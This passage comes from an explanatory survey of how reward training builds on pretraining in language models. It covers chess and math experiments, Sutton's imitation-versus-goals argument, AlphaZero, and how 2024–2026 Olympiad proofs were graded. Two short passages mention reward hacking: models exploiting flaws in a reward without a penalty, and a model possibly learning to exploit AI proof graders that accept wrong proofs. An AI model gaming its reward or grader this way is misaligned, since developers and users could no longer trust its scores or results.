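Here T is the number of pretraining tokens and N is the number of parameters. When Shen and colleagues refitted the formula, leaving out one model size at a time, b ranged from 0.016 to 0.019 and c from 0.004 to 0.014. Ten times as much pretraining data therefore added nearly 2 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reward training, while ten times as many parameters added about 1 point or less in most of the fits.

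For runs left out of the fit, the formula's predictions were typically off by about 1 point when it used the measured loss, and about 2 points when it had to predict the loss as well. The error grew to 4.8 points when all 680-million-parameter runs were left out. The general level of accuracy was easier to predict than how accuracy changed during a single run, partly because it changed little in some runs. The formula is only a local approximation, since accuracy can't keep rising with the logarithm of compute once it nears 100 percent.

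Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to approach a plateau. Shen and colleagues estimate that these ten runs would level off between 12 and 47 percent, with higher plateaus for models with lower pretraining loss. This is the most direct evidence in the four studies that pretraining affects the level that reward training reaches as well as how fast it gets there, but it comes from one very small model size.

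However, coverage, measured by pass@16, rose sharply at first only for the smallest model. For the larger models it stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, and using the same compute for more pretraining instead could raise it further.

Changes in the probabilities of individual moves help explain this. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred. Uniform sharpening, as in power sampling, fitted these changes only moderately well. Still, a move with a probability of 4 percent would appear at least once in 128 attempts more than 99 percent of the time, so others in this debate would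 count some of this tail discovery as sharpening.

To see whether the relation holds outside chess, they pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70 percent of them from a mathematics corpus. They took 14 checkpoints from this run, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and reward training. On 500 problems kept out of training, a lower pretraining loss again predicted higher accuracy after reward training, and later checkpoints also improved faster.

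This supports the chess result but is a much weaker test. Within a single run, loss falls as the number of tokens rises, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also reports only single-attempt accuracy, so it can't show whether the relation extends to coverage.

### Reward training on early checkpoints

Bansal and colleagues also measured coverage, up to 32 attempts. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they tried reward training alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by reward training. The fine-tuning used one worked solution per question.

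Reward training worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from about 2 to 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens on, reward training alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reward training, even though it used no worked solutions.

Bansal and colleagues compared coverage with and without fine-tuning before reward training. Reward training alone raised pass@32. When fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and reward training then lowered it slightly. They infer that the earlier fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning itself, causes sharpening.

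Another explanation is that fine-tuning had already made the gains that reward training would otherwise have made. From 10 billion tokens on, the two routes finished with about the same pass@32, which fits this explanation better than the idea that fine-tuning blocks exploration. Fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions per question gave a higher pass@32 than reward training. So training on varied examples can widen coverage more than training on the model's own attempts, as the earlier results on distillation suggested.

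The test also leaves it unclear how far coverage expanded. Some of Yue and colleagues' base models needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, so 32 may be too few to reveal a crossover. Part of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, although the base model's prompt included eight worked examples to help with this. For the earliest checkpoints, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* gives results from the best of four runs that differed only in random seed. In an unfavourable run at 4 billion tokens, pass@32 fell even though the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run.

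On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, reward training alone added 5 to 10 points however many attempts the model was given, but it did not match fine-tuning. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining, which made the gains from reward training much larger, enough to match ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried increasing the model to 4 billion parameters, which raised its accuracy before and after reward training but didn't increase the gain.

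### Reconciling the four studies

Ni and colleagues report that GRPO doesn't enable a model to solve deeper problems than it met in pretraining, while Zhang and colleagues report that it does. Their models had very different preparation. Ni's model had practised only one and two steps and got no three-step problems right. Zhang's had practised every length from 2 to 10 operations and could solve some problems with 11 to 14 before any reward training. Reward training needs a model to succeed at a task some of the time. Exposure to the task in pretraining matters because it usually raises the success rate, but a model can sometimes get a task right without it.

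The claim that sharpening occurs only after fine-tuning is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues used no supervised fine-tuning before reward training, yet coverage stayed flat on the problems pretraining had covered. Most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics comparisons also started from pretrained models. The remaining room for improvement explains all of these results better. Pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning can each bring a task's pass@k near its maximum, after which reward training can only make success more frequent. If the model still fails many problems but occasionally solves some of them, reward training can raise both accuracy and coverage.

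In chess, the gain from extra reward training depended more on the amount of pretraining data than on the number of parameters. The results in mathematics are consistent with this, since a larger model started from a higher level but gained no more, whereas relevant data increased the gain.

The edge of competence also moves during reward training, so Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting the model as it improves. Longer training may therefore take a model well beyond the problems it starts with, but none of the four studies tested how far.

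### What would have to hold at frontier scale

These results would carry over to frontier models only if several conditions hold. First, there must still be useful problems that the model solves rarely but measurably, with answers that a checker can verify. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 1,500 times as many as the word-problem model, so much of what people can easily test may already be well covered.

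Hard problems would also have to be made of parts the model has already learned. The synthetic tasks guarantee this, because a 20-operation problem uses the same arithmetic as a 2-operation one. A research problem may depend on an idea that has no simpler version to train on. If so, learning to solve easier problems might never enable the model to solve the research problem.

For frontier models, the prediction from pretraining loss would probably also have to use loss on relevant text. In chess, the loss measures skill at the same game that the puzzles test. A frontier model's loss averages over recipes, legal documents, code and everything else in its corpus, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in mathematics. The relation would also have to hold over much longer reward training, since most of the chess runs stopped before accuracy levelled off.

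Companies that train frontier models could test much of this by applying the same reward training to their own checkpoints from several points in pretraining. They would then measure pass@k at a large k on problems grouped by starting success rate. A stronger test would remove a narrow skill from the corpus and then restore it in small amounts, but repeating pretraining for each amount would be very expensive. Until someone publishes such results, the four studies are good evidence for how the two stages interact, but only weak evidence for where the limit lies in a frontier model.

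### Reward during pretraining

Some researchers now use rewards during pretraining, which makes the boundary between pretraining and reward training less clear. In RLP (reinforcement as a pretraining objective), Hatamizadeh and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning before it predicts the next token. A related method by Li and colleagues has the model reason about the next sentence and scores the result against the real text, so ordinary documents serve as the answer key. Bansal and colleagues trained their saved checkpoints by averaging an update from reward training with one from supervised fine-tuning at every step, leaving both objectives unchanged. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per question, but lower accuracy on a single attempt than either method alone. These methods still rely on predicting human text. AlphaZero learned chess and Go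 without human games, but a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward. If these methods become common, base models will already have learned partly from reward, so comparing a base model with its reward-trained version will no longer show everything that reward has added.

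## Learning by imitation and learning by correction towards a goal

When pretraining includes rewards, the training stage no longer shows what kind of learning is taking place. The type of feedback is a better guide. A model can learn from examples of what to write or from judgments of what it wrote. Some researchers believe that a model trained mainly on examples will never go far beyond the people who wrote them. The training experiments in this section use small Go programs and open models with at most 11 billion parameters. One set of tests also covers two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1.

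### Telling the two apart

In learning by imitation, the learner is given an example to copy, and the example is the same whatever the learner would have done. When it is corrected towards a goal instead, the learner makes its own attempt and is told how well it did, but not what a better attempt would look like.

A single token shows how much this matters. Suppose a model gives the next token in a text a probability of p. In pretraining, the software looks up the token and moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p. Now suppose the model had to guess the token and earned a reward of 1 for a match. The average update would be

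p × ∇ log p

The update has the same direction, but at p = 0.01 it is a hundred times weaker, because the model first has to sample the right token by chance.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Dwarkesh Patel used this likeness to argue against a sharp division. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token. The calculation supports his view on the direction of the update. But in pretraining, the rest of the text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model's mistakes have no consequences that it could learn to handle.

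Fine-tuning a model on its own successes uses the same loss as imitation, but it is goal-directed correction because the examples are selected by whether the model's own attempts reached the goal. Suppose developers sample eight solutions to a problem, keep the two that a checker accepts, and train the model to predict them. The first update is the basic policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO also lowers the probability of the six failures, but with fresh samples from a single problem, this only reduces the noise in the update and leaves its average direction unchanged.

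The two methods differ more as training continues, because reinforcement learning keeps drawing new attempts from the changed model, while a fixed set of old successes reflects an increasingly outdated version of it. Yuan and colleagues' control experiment suggests that this matters, since reinforcement learning carried over to deeper chains of functions and fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers did not.

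Another hard case is text in which people correct mistakes, such as a forum thread where a programmer posts faulty code, reports the error message and then posts a version that works. Training on the thread is imitation because the loss covers the faulty code as well as the repair, so a model that predicted the mistake would score better than one that wrote working code straight away. But the model also learns that a repair tends to follow a mistake, and it can later write both in one answer without any change to its parameters. A model's habit of rechecking its work may therefore have come from imitation, even if reward training made it more common.

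*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) combines imitation and correction in a different way. Its model reasons about a passage before predicting the next token, and earns a reward if the prediction matches the text. The model learns from feedback on its own attempts, but the goal is still to reproduce what someone wrote. Other rewards don't depend on human writing. A program that checks a sum, for example, would reward the correct answer even if everyone had written down the wrong one.

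### Sutton's argument about goals

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argues in an interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025) that imitation gives a model nothing to be right or wrong about.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Sutton takes this from the computer scientist John McCarthy.
2. A goal supplies a standard for actions. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward.
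3. Predicting the next token isn't a goal in this sense, because the prediction has no influence on what comes next.
4. A model trained only to predict text therefore has no standard that makes one reply right and another wrong.
5. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about some truth, which experience can then confirm or correct. Without such a truth, there is no prior knowledge.
6. A pretrained language model is therefore a poor starting point for learning from experience.

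Patel objected to the third step, arguing that pretraining does consist of making predictions and adjusting after a surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is something the model should say, not something the world does in response to the model. He also denies that language models have a model of the world, since they predict what a person would say rather than what would happen. This is too strong for much of the pretraining text, such as program outputs, laboratory results and records of chess games, where a model has to predict what happened to predict the tokens well. But none of those events happened in response to the model's own actions.

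The fifth step is the weakest when applied to reward training. A distribution over answers can be a useful prior for a goal that nobody had in mind when the model learned that distribution. For example, 15.6 percent of R1-Zero's attempts at AIME problems were correct at the start of its reward training. The checker supplied the missing standard by identifying the correct answers, which training could then reinforce.

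When Patel brought up language models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that mathematics differs from the physical world, where the consequences of actions have to be learned. He compared mathematics to planning, in which a system works out the consequences of given assumptions and can have the goal of finding a proof. Most experiments on reward training use mathematics or code, so this concession means his argument largely does not apply to them.

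Sutton also makes a historical argument, first published in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In the history of AI, methods that rely on human knowledge have done well at first and then been overtaken by general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He agreed with Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and scale up learning from experience afterwards, but said this has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this is because people become attached to the human knowledge. The pattern is some reason for caution about language models, but it doesn't identify anything that reward training couldn't do.

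They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic by reasoning alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error, which humans share with other animals. The example also suggests that imitation works well because the elders' methods are the result of many earlier failures, which those who copy them don't have to repeat. Much of the text in a pretraining corpus is also the result of correcting mistakes, since people checked their proofs and debugged their programs before publishing them.

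By 2026 Sutton's public criticism had narrowed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he divided discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. He argued that ordinary generative models produce variation but can't evaluate their new ideas, so the good ones are lost. He gave examples of systems that do evaluate their results and that he considers capable of true discovery, including AlphaZero, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code.

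RLVR has all three parts. The rollouts provide variation, the checker evaluates them, and the parameter update retains what worked. In this later version of the argument, imitation alone can't produce discoveries, but a language model that learns from a checker might. The Decoder notes that it is still unclear how far this can extend beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

### How much information a reward carries

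The feedback in imitation also contains far more information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half. At a success rate of 1 percent, a success carries 6.6 bits because it is surprising, but a failure carries only about 0.014, and the average is 0.08. The table shows how little this is if each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the low end of Interconnects' estimate for mathematics and code.

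| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 |

When a model learns by imitation, every token provides feedback. A token that the model gave a probability of one half carries one bit of information, so a million such tokens carry a million bits.

The gap is just as large over whole training runs. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts gave it at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct. If DeepSeek-V3-Base received only one bit from each of its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, it received nearly three million times as many.

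These figures exaggerate what a model can learn from text. Part of the surprise in any token comes from a writer's arbitrary choices, such as "big" over "large", which no amount of training would make predictable. The limit on what a model can learn from reward is firmer. A GRPO update changes millions of parameters, but the model generated the rollouts itself, so the verdicts on them are the only new information about which answers are right.

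This calculation supports the claim that imitation still accounts for most of what language models can do, even after heavy reward training. On this view, reward training is very useful but makes a comparatively small adjustment to abilities that came from human text. Suppose the solution to the earlier 20-step task is 200 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A program that picked tokens at random would need about 3,300 bits of luck to write it. Allowing for different wordings would lower that number, but it would still be very large. A base model that gets each step right half the time needs only 20 bits, and a trained model with a 90 percent success rate per step needs three. So pretraining removed nearly 3,300 bits, and reward training removed another 17.

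The earlier experiments on sharpening support the same conclusion, as does the fact that trained models still reason in readable language. An outcome reward doesn't measure readability, so a model that owed most of its behavior to such rewards might have drifted into text that no person could follow. R1-Zero mixed languages, but it still wrote in words. Readability is weaker evidence than the rest, because drift penalties and extra fine-tuning also help keep text readable, and familiar words can express a new idea.

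### What a bit is worth

The most important reply is that counting bits doesn't measure their value. The 17 bits in the 20-step example raise the success rate from one in a million to 12 percent. Pretraining removed 3,300 bits, but most of that reduction only got the model to produce sensible text, which is necessary for solving the problem but not enough to solve it.

A pretraining corpus also contains an enormous number of facts irrelevant to mathematics, such as the names of shops and the dates of football matches. A rule about when to distrust a calculation might take far less information to specify than these facts do, yet affect thousands of answers. ReasonMaxxer's 12-point gain from at most 1,000 bits of verdicts shows that a small amount of the right information can improve results substantially, but it also supports the claim that imitation had already supplied nearly everything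 else.

Developers' spending also suggests that they value these bits highly. xAI put as much compute into reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as into pretraining, which it would have had no reason to do if all bits were equally useful. After trillions of tokens of pretraining, more text probably brings only small improvements on the tasks customers pay for, while reinforcement learning trains the model on those tasks directly.

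Another reply is that the two kinds of learning have different limits. A model that imitates its examples perfectly reproduces their mix of good and bad work. It may still outperform individual people, for instance by combining what different people know, but its training doesn't favor a better answer over a more typical one. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one that the best mathematician would never have thought of. Human ability therefore doesn't limit the reward in a field with an exact checker, though the model still has to find the better answer before the checker can accept it.

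Rewards can also carry more information than one bit per attempt. *RLP* (2025), the method mentioned earlier in which a model reasons before predicting a token, gives a reward at every position in ordinary text:

reward = log p(next token | earlier text and reasoning) − log p(next token | earlier text)

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't reason first. If the reasoning raises the probability of the real next token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.69. So reinforcement learning can provide more information than it does with pass-or-fail rewards for long answers. But the extra information in *RLP* comes from human text, and so does its standard of success.

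When Patel asked whether reward carries enough information for someone to learn a job, Sutton said that reward is a small but crucial part of what an agent learns from. He said the agent also observes what happens after each action and builds a model of the consequences, which provides much richer feedback. Standard GRPO makes little use of this feedback. If a model runs a program and gets an error message, the message can influence the rest of that answer, but the training doesn't teach the model to predict the message.

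### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Board games provide the best evidence that reward can build great ability without human examples. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, its successor, started with random parameters, learned from games against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo.

AlphaZero also learns from more than the final result of each game. Before each move, a search explores possible continuations. The network then learns to predict both the winner and the moves that the search selected. In effect, it learns to imitate the play it produces with the help of search, which provides a detailed target at every move without any human examples.

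AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol shows what reward added to human examples. Kim, in *Can an Imitation Machine Discover*, puts the estimated probability of the move in human play at about one in 10,000. Yue and colleagues used this move as their standard for a real discovery. Yet 10,000 samples from a perfect imitator of human players in that position would probably include the move at least once, so it would not count as expansion under a coverage test with that many samples. The imitator lacked a way to tell that this move was better than the usual ones. This fits Sutton's claim that evaluation is the missing part, and it shows that sharpening can produce a discovery when an unlikely option is a good one.

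Go has several properties that make this kind of learning easier:

- Its rules are exact, so a program can simulate any game and determine the winner at almost no cost.
- A trial takes little time and does no harm, so the program can play millions of them.
- Self-play provides an opponent of equal strength at every stage. Even a player that moves at random wins about half its games against a copy of itself.

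The last property keeps the success rate near 50 percent throughout training, where each win or loss provides the most information. A mathematics problem doesn't become easier for a weak learner, and a language model with random parameters would fail every attempt. Mathematics and programming also have exact rules and quick trials, but developers have to find problems of suitable difficulty and keep replacing them as the model improves. Much other work that people do in language has no reliable checker, and in experimental science a single trial can take months.

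Patel relayed a point from the philosopher Toby Ord that MuZero, a later DeepMind system, had to train separately for each game. Ord wondered whether rewards carry so little information that a program can learn only one thing at a time. Sutton answered that the method is general and that MuZero's makers hadn't tried to build one agent for all the games. Either way, AlphaZero's success shows that learning from reward isn't generally limited to human ability, but it doesn't show that a language model's training meets the conditions that made that success possible.

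### The case for reward from the beginning

In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should be trained more like AlphaZero. They suspect that next-token prediction teaches a model to exploit superficial patterns in text, and that later reward training can't fully undo this. For instance, a model that sees many finished sums might learn which symbols usually follow which without learning to add.

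AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in several ways, so Han and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a 9×9 board. One program learned from reward alone. The other learned first from games by the top 100 players, then from reward with a KL penalty for moving away from human play. The table shows how often the reward-only program won.

| Opponent | Wins for the program trained only by reward |
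|---|---|
| Human games only | 100% |
| Human games, then reward with a penalty of 0.1 | 66% |
| Human games, then reward with a penalty of 0.5 | 92% |

The program that started from human games did much better when the penalty was weaker. This suggests that the penalty held it back at least as much as the human games did, and Han and colleagues accept that without a penalty both programs could eventually reach the same level. They kept the penalty because language models trained without one tend to exploit flaws in the reward and produce gibberish. This danger is serious with learned reward models but less severe with exact checkers. DeepSeek, for instance, used only a very weak penalty for R1-Zero, though penalties in Go and in text aren't directly comparable. The experiment is therefore good evidence against tying a program closely to human examples, but much weaker evidence against starting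 from them.

Han and colleagues also tested whether existing models could apply familiar algorithms in two obscure programming languages. One has only eight commands, and the other, Befunge, has programs that run across a two-dimensional grid. The prompts explained the full rules and included worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Eight commands: print two letters, one example | Eight commands: copy a string | Befunge: factorial |
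|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

They take the low scores as a sign that the models' reasoning is tied to what they have seen. The result for o1 fits their theory less well. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning after ordinary pretraining, and if SemiAnalysis is right that it started from GPT-4o, later training raised the same base model from almost complete failure to 95 percent on one task, so pretraining hadn't prevented it from improving. But OpenAI hasn't published enough to separate the effect of reward from that of other training or of longer reasoning. o1 also still failed the factorial task and nearly every sorting problem. These models are from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

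Han and colleagues acknowledge that reward training on ordinary language is hopeless for a model that starts with random parameters. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, where random attempts sometimes succeed, then gradually enlarging the vocabulary until the model can move on to natural language. They would also give the model a short context window and a separate memory, so that it couldn't rely on accidental patterns across long texts.

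They raise several objections to their own proposal. Gathering experience during training takes far more resources than reading stored text. Artificial tasks may teach habits that don't transfer to language, which would replace one narrow starting point with another. It may also be impossible to separate reasoning from knowledge, since even a simple choice of words can depend on both. No experiment in their paper tests the complete proposal, so for language models the comparison with AlphaZero is still an analogy.

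### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback in a language model. Chu, Zhai and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images, some supervised fine-tuning so that it would answer in a stable format. They then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

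One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this new rule. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model learned to give moves as compass directions, such as "north", but the test required relative directions, such as "left". The table gives percentage accuracy under the new rules. The navigation figures are for single moves, not whole routes.

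| Task | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved all four results and fine-tuning made all four worse, but the title claims more than the table supports. The gains in the card game are only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still failed about 85 percent of the time. In text navigation, an accuracy of 1.3 percent is so low that the fine-tuned model was probably still answering with compass directions. It may have learned a rigid habit without losing its ability to navigate.

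The two methods differed in more than the type of feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model could revise its answer after a message from the checker, so it practised responding to new information. It also trained on text it had written itself, which tends to change a model less than unfamiliar text does. Researchers could isolate the effect of the verdicts by comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers, allowing the same number of attempts and opportunities to revise in both.

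Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen 1.5B had to choose which of four vectors was at right angles to a given one. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Training | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 89 |
| Reward only | 94 | 93 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward | 100 | 80 |

The fine-tuning examples contained only the final answers. The model learned to answer without working through the problem, so the later reward training had no reasoning to reinforce. Examples with full solutions could have had the opposite effect, as the earlier results on distillation suggest. Both experiments show that imitating a narrow set of answers can damage abilities the model already has, but not that imitation in general leads to memorising. Pretraining is also imitation, and it gave these models most of the ability they had before the experiments.

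These results also don't conflict with the finding that distillation expands coverage while reward training often doesn't. Chu and colleagues tested whether a skill still works when the rules change, and a method can do well on that test and badly on coverage, or the reverse.

### Learning that continues after training

In his introduction to the interview, Patel gives his own best version of Sutton's view, which is that language models can't learn on the job. Once training ends, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, and it can use new information only while it is in the model's context, the text the model is currently working with. Sutton argues that no training could anticipate everything, because the world is too large and every workplace has its own people and problems. He wants an agent to keep updating its parameters from experience throughout its life.

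There is a stronger argument that no model with fixed parameters could acquire this ability by imitation. Suppose a language model were trained on records of programs like AlphaZero as they learned. It might predict how such a program would play after a few more games. But to predict its play after another million, the model would have to reproduce the effect of the parameter updates from all those games within its own calculations. The only practical way to find out what long training produces is to carry it out, updating actual parameters. The same would apply to a model trained by reward to learn within its context, since its parameters would also stay fixed afterwards.

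One objection is that a model doesn't need to copy another learner exactly. It could keep notes, reread them and build on them, as a scientist does with a notebook. How well this works probably depends on how much of the material is new to the model. Notes about a client's preferences use concepts the model already has. Han and colleagues' obscure languages were harder even though the prompt contained all the rules, which suggests that the models of that time couldn't use unfamiliar concepts fluently just from reading about them. Better models might manage much more, and the limit isn't clear.

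The argument also allows for reward training, because that does change the parameters. A developer could have a model attempt problems, use a checker to select the correct solutions, train the model on them, and repeat this indefinitely. This would be continual learning in the full sense, and most of the parts already exist for mathematics. But neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, which The Decoder reports is the main unsolved problem in Sutton's own plans. It is also unclear whether such a loop would keep producing useful new concepts or stop once it had fully exploited the ones that came from people.

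## Olympiad scores from 2024 to 2026 and how the systems were trained

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, and since 2024 it has been the best-known test of how well AI systems write proofs. The highest scores come from closed systems whose developers publish little about training. Scores from before and after reward training are available for two open systems, SU-01 and NVIDIA's Nemotron entry, so they are better evidence of what that training adds.

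### The contest and its marking

Contestants must be under 20. They sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns little. The medal cutoffs change from year to year.

The post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* explains how the IMO decides marks. Coordinators work from a confidential marking scheme, hear from team leaders, and consult other coordinators to keep marks consistent. An outside expert may be just as good at finding errors but could still award a different number of points.

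### Who graded the scores

| Year | System | Score | Gold cutoff | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Two mathematicians, for Google DeepMind |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 35 | Former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | 29 | IMO graders, by NVIDIA's account |
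| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers, by the company's account |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers, by one press account |
| 2026 | Four systems in an investor's test | 42 | 29 | AI agents, by one press account |

In 2024 Google DeepMind's two systems solved four of the six Olympiad problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the systems took two to three days of computing time. The systems therefore worked under easier conditions than the students did.

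Both 2025 systems wrote ordinary prose and kept to the contest's time limits. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists, not the IMO, graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google's score was officially certified. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as saying that IMO coordinators and experts had graded and certified Google's result. According to Dawn (2025), Google also cited confirmation of the 35 points from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar.

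Some people at the contest disputed how official the grading was. The coordinator's post describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to assess scripts on the spot. Another post, *IMO 2025* (2025), argues that consulting a few coordinators is very different from official grading. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing they used. So even a certified score shows only that the submitted proofs were good.

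Two Chinese companies announced in July 2026 that their systems had achieved perfect scores of 42 at the IMO. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) attributes both claims to the companies and quotes no organiser. Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, said it submitted its solutions to the IMO for grading and allowed no human intervention. The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026) writes that the organisers graded both systems but gives no source. Without a statement from the organisers, the two scores are plausible company claims. Seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42.

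The other perfect scores come from Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, who gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math. Jurnalul reports, again without a source, that agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading. AI graders can give too many points. In NVIDIA's run, two separate AI evaluations put the total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from the two problems that were hardest for the system, on which it received one point each.

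Axiom's system, AxiomProver, relies less on a grader than the others do because it writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports proofs of all six of Axiom's formal versions of the 2026 problems, both with the closed GPT-5.6 and with the open Kimi K3. A grader must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *Magenta* (2026), which combines prose reasoning with Lean, adds a final judge for this and rejects a solution if part of the prose argument is missing from the formal proof.

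### Searching for formal proofs

AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with the kind of search that AlphaZero used in board games. The network proposed a step in Lean, Lean applied it and returned what was left to prove, and the search explored the most promising continuations. A finished proof earned a reward and became training material for the network. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, using a language model to suggest constructions and a separate program to deduce their consequences.

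Few people write formal proofs, so Google DeepMind used a language model to translate problems written in ordinary language into Lean, and trained AlphaProof on millions of the resulting statements. Even a bad translation is usable, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations of the problem and trained on them during the contest. Some variations are easier than the original, so training on them can raise a success rate that starts near zero. AlphaProof's parameters therefore changed between receiving one of these problems and solving it.

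Lean checks proofs exactly, so AlphaProof could not earn a reward with a lucky answer or a persuasive but flawed argument. Its results are therefore good evidence that reward and search can produce difficult proofs, but weaker evidence about language models that reason in prose, because those models don't get Lean's feedback after each step or search over steps.

### Rewarding proofs in prose

No program can check ordinary written proofs exactly, so developers train language models to grade them. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open system from 2025, has a model that writes proofs, a verifier that grades them, and a second verifier that checks the grading. Later open projects borrowed its design.

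Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured how often such graders are wrong. They used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, to judge 300 proofs, and compared the verdicts with those of three closed models from other companies. The reward-trained version judged each proof eight times and still gave full marks every time to 12 percent of the wrong proofs. Also requiring full marks in eight judgments by a version trained by imitation cut this to 1 percent, but this combined test rejected 81 percent of the correct proofs.

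NVIDIA chose the strict rule for the contest because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, whereas a correct proof that the panel rejects stays in the pool and can still be improved or submitted. Even so, all the judges gave full marks to one proof that had a counterexample. In training, a model could learn to exploit such errors.

### Hours of search per problem

The systems that write prose also get many more attempts than a student. They commonly generate several solutions and submit the best one, which Scientific American compares to letting a group of students work separately and then hand in only their best script.

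NVIDIA's entry began with 384 attempts at each problem. If the panel accepted none, the system picked up to 16 of the best proofs, attached the panel's criticisms, and asked for 192 revisions. It repeated this for up to eight rounds. The system used 5.6 million tokens to reach the proof it submitted for Problem 1, and 312 million for Problem 6. The six problems took 1,464 GPU-hours in total, spread over enough chips to have each proof ready within 100 minutes of the start of its session.

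The software around a model can change its score as much as a training stage might. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models' scores in their developers' agent software with their scores in AutoFyn, another agent system. AI auditors gave 7 points only for a complete proof and none if an essential step was left unproved, and three former medallists reviewed the audits. On the 2026 problems, the open model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its developer's software and 32.0 in AutoFyn, with no change to its parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2 points, and Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both systems. More elaborate software didn't help the weaker models solve Problem 3, which they failed in all 18 of their runs.

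### SU-01 after each stage

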